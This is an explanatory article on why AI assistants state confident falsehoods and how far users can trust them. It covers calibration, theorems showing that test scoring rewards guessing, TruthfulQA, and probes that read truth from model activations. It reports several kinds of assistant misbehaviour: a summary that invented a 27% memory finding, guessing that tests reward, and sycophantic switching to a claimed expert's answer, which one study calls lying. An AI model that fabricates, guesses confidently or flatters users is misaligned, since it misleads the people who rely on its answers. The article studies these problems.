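# Telling True Claims from False Ones and Public Trust in AI Assistants

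## What it means to trust an assistant's answers

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All of them sometimes state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones. People who know the subject can spot the false statements, but those who asked because they didn't know usually can't, so they have to decide how far to trust everything the assistant says.

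In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. The summary credited the paper with proving that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper describes poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people with mental health needs and one in Bristol for refugees and people seeking asylum. Illingworth and Jack read the participants' poems to learn what they knew and thought about environmental change. Nobody measured memory, the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper, and the summary also got the year of publication wrong. The summary read like an abstract, and an exact percentage makes a claim look as if someone has checked it, so Illingworth caught the errors only because he had written the paper.

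One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, and it happens less often than before. Illingworth used to get references to works that did not exist, but now he almost never does. The International AI Safety Report for 2026 also found that such errors have become less common, according to Vietnam Investment Review. Illingworth worries that people stop looking for mistakes once they become rare. The mistakes he finds now are also harder to spot, because the source is real but the summary presents a correlation as a cause.

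### How an assistant produces an answer

Each assistant runs on a language model, a program that developers train in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. In the second stage, post-training, developers use examples, ratings and rewards to turn the model into an assistant. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that false statements survive both stages because one-off facts leave no pattern to learn and because the usual tests score a lucky guess higher than a blank answer.

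People commonly call these statements hallucinations, though writers disagree about what the word covers. Some apply it to any factual error a model makes. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reserve it for confident errors and treat a wrong answer as a hypothesis if it comes with a fair warning that it may be wrong. The narrower sense, in which a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence, suits questions of trust better because users can act on a warning.

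A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is the separate ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by giving higher confidence to the right ones. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer. This model is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A model that always abstains never hallucinates but is useless, so an error count means little without the number of questions answered.

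### Truthfulness and honesty

People often use "truthful" and "honest" interchangeably. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, pull them apart with three definitions, where S stands for any statement:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

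A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Honesty alone is not enough, since an honest system with false beliefs will pass them on. The summary of Illingworth's paper was untruthful, but the summary alone doesn't show whether it was also dishonest, because that depends on what the model "believed" about the paper.

It is a stretch to say that a computer program has beliefs. Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing to a system the beliefs that would predict its behaviour where it acts competently and would correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. Yona and colleagues instead measure how likely a model is to contradict itself when asked the same question again, which is easier. On their account, a model is faithful to its own uncertainty if it hedges the answers that would vary and states the rest plainly. A perfectly faithful model can still give the same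 false answer every time, which Yona and colleagues call an honest mistake.

Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to truthfulness rather than honesty, because an inspector can check a statement against the world without looking inside the model. A rule requiring only honesty would also leave a loophole. If training rewards a falsehood and punishes dishonesty, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. They would require systems only to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of its day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. That seems a sensible rule for developers. But no assistant is completely truthful, and honesty about which answers are shaky helps users live with the remaining errors.

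### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property, and either can exist without the other. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust has value for the person who gives it only if it is well placed. For example, investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. She is critical of opinion polls on trust because they record attitudes, which are poor evidence about the things they are directed at. A survey showing that people trust assistants more than they did last year therefore doesn't establish whether they should.

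Trusting an answer is also different from relying on it, which means acting on it. People often rely on what they don't trust. In her 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier describes shoppers who keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, because they have to eat. In her view, trusting someone also involves depending on their good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they weren't depending on his good will.

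Most use of an assistant looks like reliance rather than trust by Baier's standard, since it is doubtful that a language model bears anyone good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objections that people trust strangers without presuming their good will, and that a confidence trickster depends on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts developers as objects of trust in their own right. It distinguishes competence trust, which concerns whether the assistant has the skills for its job, from alignment trust, which concerns whether the assistant or its developers have the right motives. Someone harmed by acting on a false answer might reasonably feel let down by the company, whatever they feel about the program.

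*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted when it results from the system's trustworthiness. The paper proposes a causal test, which is to change how trustworthy the system is and see whether the trust changes. If someone trusts an assistant because it writes well, their trust would stay the same if the answers got worse, so it is unwarranted even while the answers are good. Trust that passes the test and closely tracks the system's reliability would be neither more nor less than that reliability justifies.

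### What an unmarked error costs

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 90 of them are right. Relying on a right answer gains the user 1 point, and relying on a wrong one loses 10, as it might when the question is about a drug dose or a tax deadline. A user who relies on every answer ends up with 90 − 100 = −10, which is worse than the zero they would get by relying on none, though relying on none means giving up 90 right answers. Evans and colleagues make the general point that people who can't tell truths from falsehoods can only disbelieve the falsehoods by disbelieving the truths as well.

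Now suppose the assistant flags 20 of its answers as doubtful, and 9 of the 10 wrong answers are among them. The user ignores the flagged answers and relies on the other 80, of which 79 are right. That yields 79 − 10 = 69. The assistant is no more accurate than before, but without flags it would have to cut its errors from ten to two for the user to do as well.

How much the flags are worth depends on where they fall:

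| Answers the user relies on | Right | Wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 90 | 10 | −10 |
| 80, after 20 flags placed at random (on average) | 72 | 8 | −8 |
| 80, after 20 flags that catch 6 errors | 76 | 4 | 36 |
| 80, after 20 flags that catch 9 errors | 79 | 1 | 69 |

Catching nine errors out of ten is optimistic. Researchers often score how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In this example, flags that catch nine errors would score about 0.89, and flags that catch six about 0.72. Yona and colleagues find that published methods cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They also simulated a model with a 25% error rate and a score of 0.71, and found that cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The row with six caught errors is therefore closer to what current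 methods achieve, and it is still much better than −10.

The result also depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer subtracted only 1, relying on everything would yield 80 and relying on only the unflagged answers would yield 78, so using the flags would be slightly worse. The flags start to help once an error does about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Errors in medicine or law almost always do that much harm, though errors on pub-quiz questions may never do so.

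OpenAI published a real comparison of this kind in 2025, using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model answered nearly everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but with the payoffs above it would score −726 per hundred questions, compared with −238 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Nobody should have relied on either model for questions that hard, but gpt-5-thinking-mini would have done about a third as much damage.

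### Where the distinction gets lost

A user can act on the difference between a true answer and a false one only if that difference exists in the model and appears in the reply, and the user notices it.

Sometimes a model has no internal signal that its answer is false. Yona and colleagues cite several studies that found factual errors with high internal confidence, where nothing the researchers measured distinguished the false answer from a true one. Evans and colleagues would call such a model "deluded". Making it more honest would not help, because it needs better knowledge or a source to consult.

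In other cases there is some sign of the model's doubt, but the reply doesn't show it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. The differences between the answers are a usable sign of doubt, but anyone who asked once would have seen a single date with no hedge. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth, can have the same effect. A model that would answer a neutral question correctly may answer wrongly to agree with an opinion the user has stated.

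Sometimes a warning appears on the screen and still does no good. O'Neill describes hospital consent forms that disclose the risks in full but that hardly any patients can understand, so the forms protect the doctors without informing most patients. An assistant that prints the same caution under every answer does much the same thing. Readers learn to skip the caution, and they lose nothing by doing so because it appears under right and wrong answers alike.

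### The fallible sources people already use

A sceptic could say that none of this is unique to AI. Encyclopedias contain mistakes and doctors misdiagnose, yet people have long relied on both without asking for a flag on each sentence.

The usual reply is that people have ways to judge those sources. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can assess a speaker without knowing the subject, and he begins with evidence about the speaker. If a stranger makes a sophisticated mathematical claim, it deserves more belief if the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor than a nine-year-old. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether the witness was there and has good eyesight. O'Neill adds that in public life people lean on indirect evidence such as qualifications, professional codes, guarantees and audits, which are fallible but "not stupid".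 A good doctor also gives patients evidence about each answer. Yona and colleagues observe that patients value doctors for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis they are still testing.

Some of these cues are less reliable with an assistant. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018) lists the usual signs of an expert: education and experience, a track record, professional standing, awards, and speaking easily and confidently about the field. In people, the last sign is some evidence of knowledge, because fluency in a subject normally takes years to acquire. A language model is fluent in every subject, including those where its answers are poor. Goldman describes a man who names the make and colour of passing cars and turns out to be wearing a blindfold. An assistant is more like a man who wears the blindfold for one car in ten and sounds the same whether or not he can see.

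The sceptic still has a point, because assistants do have reputations, published test scores and companies that answer for them. Those are real grounds for trust, but they describe the assistant as a whole rather than any single answer. The user in the example relied on a reputation for being right 90% of the time and ended up at −10. Encyclopedias have a further advantage because every reader of an article sees the same words, so one reader who knows better can report a mistake for everyone. Evans and colleagues note that conversational AI instead gives each person a different text. Illingworth, for example, was the only person who saw the sentence about the 27%.

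He now asks for the original source of every number and of every statement he plans to repeat, and he opens each source himself because a model can invent sources too. Checking a figure takes him about two minutes. At that rate, a user would need more than three hours to check all 100 answers in the example and 40 minutes to check the 20 flagged ones.

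## Why language models produce confident false statements

Language models learn from text that is mostly true, and they produce falsehoods partly because they repeat the mistakes in it. Kalai and colleagues show that this can't be the only cause. In a paper released as a preprint in September 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026, they prove that a model fitted to error-free text should still generate some errors. They then argue that the later stages of training leave many errors in place because the standard tests reward guessing. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

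### Generating statements and judging them

A language model gives every possible text a probability of being generated. Anyone who can read these probabilities can use them to judge statements, by accepting those with a high probability and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that if this method often misjudges statements, a calibrated model must also often generate false ones.

They start with all the plausible texts of some kind, for instance every statement that gives a date for Adam Kalai's birthday. V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. Half the test statements come from the same source as the training text, which contains only valid statements, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of statements it misjudges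 is err_iiv, short for "is it valid", and the share of errors in what the model generates is err. By Theorem 1 in the *Nature* paper,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the source above the cutoff of 1/|E| and the share of the model's output above it.

The factor of 2 comes from the false statements that the judge accepts. The model generates each of these with a probability above 1/|E|. Each appears in the test with half the probability 1/|E|, because the errors share half the test equally. Each therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

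Now suppose the judge rejects some true statements, which make up 40% of the source and therefore 20% of the test. If the model is calibrated, 40% of its output also comes from below the cutoff. Very little of that output can be true, because at most |V| true statements fall below the cutoff and none has a probability above 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 40% must therefore be false, which is again twice the 20%. The theorem subtracts |V|/|E| to allow for the few true statements, and δ to allow for a model that isn't calibrated. The proof doesn't involve the order of words, although Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* attributes the factor of 2 to mistakes accumulating from word to word.

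A model is asked for one person's birthday, which was not in its training data, and for now it cannot answer "I don't know". One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It correctly rejects the errors but also rejects the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The floor on the model's error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and its actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

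When a model easily separates valid texts from errors, as it does with spelling, err_iiv is close to zero, and so is the floor. The theorem also gives no useful bound for yes-or-no questions, where |V|/|E| is 1 and cancels the other terms, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Spelling has rules, so a model can learn from some words how to spell others, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it work out another person's. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the difference with photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it determine a pet's birthday from a photograph.

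Some facts like these will be missing from any training text, and the number that appear exactly once indicates how many. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a net are the only ones of their species there, then roughly a fifth of the butterflies still flying about belong to species that the net has missed. Theorem 3 applies the same reasoning to arbitrary facts:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

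Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples that answer a question found nowhere else in the training data. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question c, which is 364 for a birthday, and "min" means the smallest such number across all questions. N is the number of training examples. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%.

Suppose 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in a training set of a billion examples. The theorem's two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so a calibrated model gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues drop these small terms and put the minimum at 20%. With a million examples, the minimum would fall to about 8%, because a smaller sample gives a rougher estimate. Country capitals appear repeatedly in the text, so their singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them,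 and models rarely get them wrong.

In the proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in a supplement, the errors fall on birthdays that appear nowhere in the training text. A model may perfectly remember the birthdays that appear only once, which matter only as a way of estimating how many are missing. The proof treats each missing birthday as if someone had picked it at random after training ended, since nothing in training could have depended on it. The supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is almost exactly the minimum. It memorises every answer in the training text and picks at random when it answers anything else.

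Real models do worse than that on some facts. Made-up references have been among the best-known hallucinations, even though authors list their articles on web pages, CVs and reference lists, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to the model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A model can also be poorly suited to its task. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Language models process text in chunks such as "D" and "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

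Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between one-off facts and errors by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on facts about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have made more false statements, but these models became less calibrated as the share of one-off facts rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from that share.

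Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models on invented biographies and found the same relationship. They also deliberately miscalibrated a model by repeating 5% of its training examples ten times towards the end of training, which cut its false statements by about 40% with little change in accuracy. In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's assistants, repeating examples late in training made things worse, and repeating them early cut false statements by only 8–10%. The direction of the effect supports the theory, but the percentages can't be expected to hold for models thousands of times larger.

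### From pretrained model to assistant

These results apply to models straight out of pretraining, because pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gives too much or too little probability to the texts above the cutoff, rescaling that probability would improve its predictions of its training text, so training should remove most of the gap. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards.

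An assistant doesn't have to keep δ small. In the unknown birthday example, if the model always says "I don't know" while the source always gives a date, the model makes no errors. All of the model's output lies above the cutoff and none of the source's does, so δ is 1 and the floor drops below zero. Here, δ measures calibration in a special sense, by comparing what a model generates with what people write. An assistant that says "I don't know" far more often than people do is miscalibrated in this sense, even if its stated confidence matches its accuracy perfectly.

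The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable, although Live Science reports it that way. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It uses a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result by Xu and colleagues, who prove that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. But they count any mismatch with the truth as a hallucination, which seems to include answering "I don't know". Their result is therefore less worrying than it sounds for a user who wants to avoid being misled.

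Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text wouldn't be enough to prevent confident false statements. A calibrated model would say "I don't know" as often as the phrase appears in that text and guess the rest of the time. Post-training has to teach the model to abstain when it lacks the answer.

The theorem also makes three simplifying assumptions. It treats every text as either valid or an error, so a long biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is false throughout. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask the same sorts of questions as that text contains. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where either of these last two assumptions fails. That seems right, since neither failure would give the model any extra information about a birthday missing from its training text.

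### Why guessing pays

A model that is asked for 365 birthdays it has never seen will score zero if it always answers "I don't know." If it guesses a date every time, it can expect to score one point and make 364 false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that when a right answer earns 1 point and any other response earns 0, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

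Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing software bugs, gives a wrong fix the same score as an admission that the model couldn't find one. The exception is WildBench, which uses real users' requests and a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so even there a made-up answer may score higher than "I don't know". Several of the tests also use a language model as the grader, which sometimes marks long, wrong answers as correct.

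Developers use these scores to choose their data, their methods and the models they release. Kalai and colleagues conclude that assistants always answer as if they were taking an exam. Their proof shows that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much of today's hallucination it causes. A developer can resist this incentive, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly below o4-mini on accuracy.

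The classic remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than the confidence threshold, t = L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, t is 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right should then abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. With an 80% chance, its expected score is 0.2, so it should answer.

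The same formula explains why the user who relied on all 100 answers ended up at −10. Each wrong answer subtracted 10 from that user's total, so the threshold was 10/11, or about 91%, but the assistant was right only 90% of the time.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing errors is an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each test question, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model has no way to determine whether a 60% chance of being right is high enough to answer, and a model tuned to one penalty will do badly under another. If the penalty is stated, a single model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large. They also want well-known tests to adopt open rubrics, because leaderboards rarely include separate hallucination tests.

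One experiment tested this on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, using four models released by late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). It compared each model's plain answers with a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, plain | Ordinary accuracy, with check | Stated penalty of 1, plain | Stated penalty of 1, with check |
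|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in every model but also lowered every model's accuracy score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the check improved every score.

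Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself, not from telling the models about it. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the check still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling GPT-5 about the penalty mainly raised the score of its plain answers, from 0.05 to 0.18. The check also scored slightly higher than plain answers when the experimenters said in the question that errors carried no penalty, but in that case they had changed the check to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

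A new run of the comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini gives better evidence for stating the scoring rules. On the ordinary version of the test, o4-mini again had higher accuracy, 20.6% to 16.0%, largely because GPT-5-mini abstained so often, including on some questions it could have answered correctly. When the question said that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and led by 21.8% to 20.2%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

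At the higher stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four of the larger models scored below zero on their plain answers, so each would have done better by refusing every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but far too little to avoid a negative score.

Kalai and colleagues admit that real users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be. A model could therefore learn to follow a confidence threshold stated in a test and still guess when a user asks a question without one. Tests could measure whether a model adjusts to the stakes without being told them, by setting unstated penalties that match the harm each error would do, but people would first have to agree on those harms. The scoring also leaves out hedged answers, such as "probably in the autumn", which are often more useful than a specific date or a refusal.

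Live Science predicts that users accustomed to confident answers would abandon ChatGPT if the proposed fix made it say "I don't know" to 30% of queries. The article calls 30% a conservative estimate based on the paper, but the paper contains no such estimate for everyday use. The paper's 20% figure comes from an example about strangers' birthdays, which most people rarely ask about. The prediction about users relies on the article author's experience with an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings. That experience is a reason to worry about how users would react, but it isn't much evidence about AI assistants.

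Live Science also objects that estimating uncertainty takes extra computing, and the consistency check does run the model three times instead of once. Live Science accepts that this would be worth paying for in medicine or finance but doubts that it would be for a free chatbot. The objection is weaker against training methods that teach a model to abstain without generating several answers, because most of their extra computing happens before anyone uses the model.

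### Errors when the model has the facts

Models can hallucinate even when they have the relevant facts, as well as when they lack them, as in the birthday example. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that could fit either of two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a model has to decide whether a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The answer is Fermi, but a model may favor Einstein because text about special relativity nearly always mentions him.

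Eight set-ups of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek were tested on 2,925 such questions without web search. Error rates ran from 2.5% to 37% when the models were given only the candidates' names. Many errors remained even when the model had correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts.

Models make the same kind of mistake on common-sense questions. Hu and colleagues describe someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 everyday questions like this, Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. The questions are designed to trick the models, so these figures don't show how often they fail in normal use.

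Hu and colleagues argue that these errors occur because an association that is very common in the training text can outweigh a detail in the question. Their theorem to this effect assumes that the rest of the question doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Their experiments are more persuasive, and show that a model can fail because a pattern is too familiar, unlike the birthday errors, which arise because there is no pattern. More training text would help with missing facts, but not necessarily with errors caused by familiar patterns.

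### Falsehoods learned from people

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can make errors even when its training text contains none. But real training text is full of superstitions, conspiracy theories and honest mistakes, and a model that predicts it well will reproduce them. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call these imitative falsehoods. They wrote 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and politics that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One imitative falsehood from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, was that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis.

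The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The test counts "no comment" as truthful, and only 21% of that model's answers were both true and informative. Larger models in a family were generally less truthful than smaller ones. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

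As the mirror example suggests, small models did well partly by giving uninformative answers. That doesn't fully explain the results, because larger models also did worse when choosing between ready-made answers. Lin and colleagues had also removed questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which biased the test against that model. But the pattern held in a different family of models, where the largest was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The results fit the idea that models that are better at imitating human text are also better at imitating its mistakes.

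The trend has since reversed for finished assistants. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now often score highest. Kalai and colleagues credit post-training with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. That makes sense, since developers can anticipate and correct popular myths, but there are far too many missing birthdays to correct one by one.

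A good score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA may partly reflect how true answers tend to be worded. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on the original version without using the questions. Evans, Chua and Lin responded with a new version that offers only two answers per question, but the wording still helps identify the true one. *Judging by the Cover* describes a program that picks the true answer 68.9% of the time, where chance would be 50%, using only six surface features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations.

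A model can avoid repeating popular myths and still answer few factual questions correctly. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), a small version of DeepSeek-R1 gave truthful answers to 70% of the questions on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular myths, in the version where models write their own answers. It got only 4% right on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge.

Models can also imitate falsehoods in the prompt, not just those in their training text. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested how models respond to prompts containing misleading examples. Among the pretrained Qwen3 models, larger ones were better at learning from examples in general but worse at resisting misleading ones. Among finished assistants, GPT-5.6 Sol gave answers consistent with reality 55% of the time, and no other leading model in the comparison reached 45%.

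Learned falsehoods are harder to catch than invented ones. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so a consistency check would have made it abstain. A model that has learned the superstition about mirrors will probably give the same answer twice, so the check will miss the error.

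## Whether models represent truth internally

Comparing a model's answers can't expose an error that the model repeats every time, but looking inside the model might. As a language model processes a sentence, it computes thousands of numbers called activations. If these differ between true and false sentences, a program could detect the difference and warn the user about false ones.

### How a truth probe works

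A truth probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations for sentences they know to be true or false. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and false ones of the same form. They fed each sentence to a model and recorded the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model had processed the whole sentence. A model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces its own list of activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list.

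Call one of these lists h. The probe has a weight for every number in it, which gives a matching list w, and it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The term w·h is the sum of the activations in h, each multiplied by its weight in w. The constant b shifts this total, and σ turns the result into p, the probability that the sentence is true. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b were 0. A sentence with activations of 1.5 and 1 would get a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88. One with activations of 0.5 and 2 would get a total of −1 and a probability of 0.27. Researchers call w a "truth direction" because true sentences lie further along it than false ones.

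A probe's success on its training sentences proves little, because with 4,096 weights it can separate the true sentences from the false ones by any difference between them, such as length. Researchers therefore test it on new topics, on negated sentences and on the model's own answers. The usual score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means that the probe almost always ranks false sentences above true ones.

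### The first probes and the objection to them

Burns and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without labels showing which statements were true. They added "True" or "False" to each statement and looked for a direction that assigned the two versions opposite truth values. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labelled statements and a small neural network instead of the linear formula. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that the linear formula was enough, and that their truth directions also worked on new topics and sentence structures.

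Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied whether models can predict what they know, using the models' outputs rather than their activations. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) describes one of their methods, in which the researcher shows the model its own answer and reads off the probability it gives to the word "True". This method doesn't require training a separate classifier. How well these probabilities match the model's accuracy is a separate question.

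*Still no lie detector for language models* (2024) found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. A probe that tracked truth should classify those correctly too. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a probe may instead track something that correlates with truth in its training sentences, such as how commonly a statement is made. "Paris is not in Australia" is as true as "Paris is in France", but people rarely write it. This matters to users because people also often repeat myths, so a probe for what is commonly said would give a high score to the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

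### Larger models and harder tests

Probes have trouble with negation partly because they are reading the wrong layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same form. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, because they classified true sentences as false and false ones as true. This would be expected if the early layers encode whether places such as Paris and Australia go together, but not the effect of the word "not". By the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled both kinds of sentence.

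Probes also carry over to negated sentences better in larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this on six topics. The probes failed on all six in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Negation, a fair objection to the early probes, is therefore a much weaker objection to probes on large models.

Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting, such as that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A model may be able to recall where every city is and still have to count to evaluate the statement. In these cases the truth signal appeared only in later layers, and probes transferred much less well as the number of steps grew. The researchers conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model only has to recall a fact.

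In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with a wider range of true and false statements, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the type of statement it was trained on and also did well on the other four. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers. To collect these, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a note from a supposed expert ("I have a PhD in Mathematics from Berkeley") who favoured a particular answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer.

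Ying and colleagues call these answers lies, which assumes that the model still "believed" its first answer. But an expert's opinion is also evidence, and if the model had revised its estimate in response, a truth probe would have had no lie to detect. However, a probe trained on all the statement types, including the sycophantic answers, did well on every type, so the activations do change in some way when the model gives in. To train such a probe, a developer first has to collect labelled examples of sycophancy.

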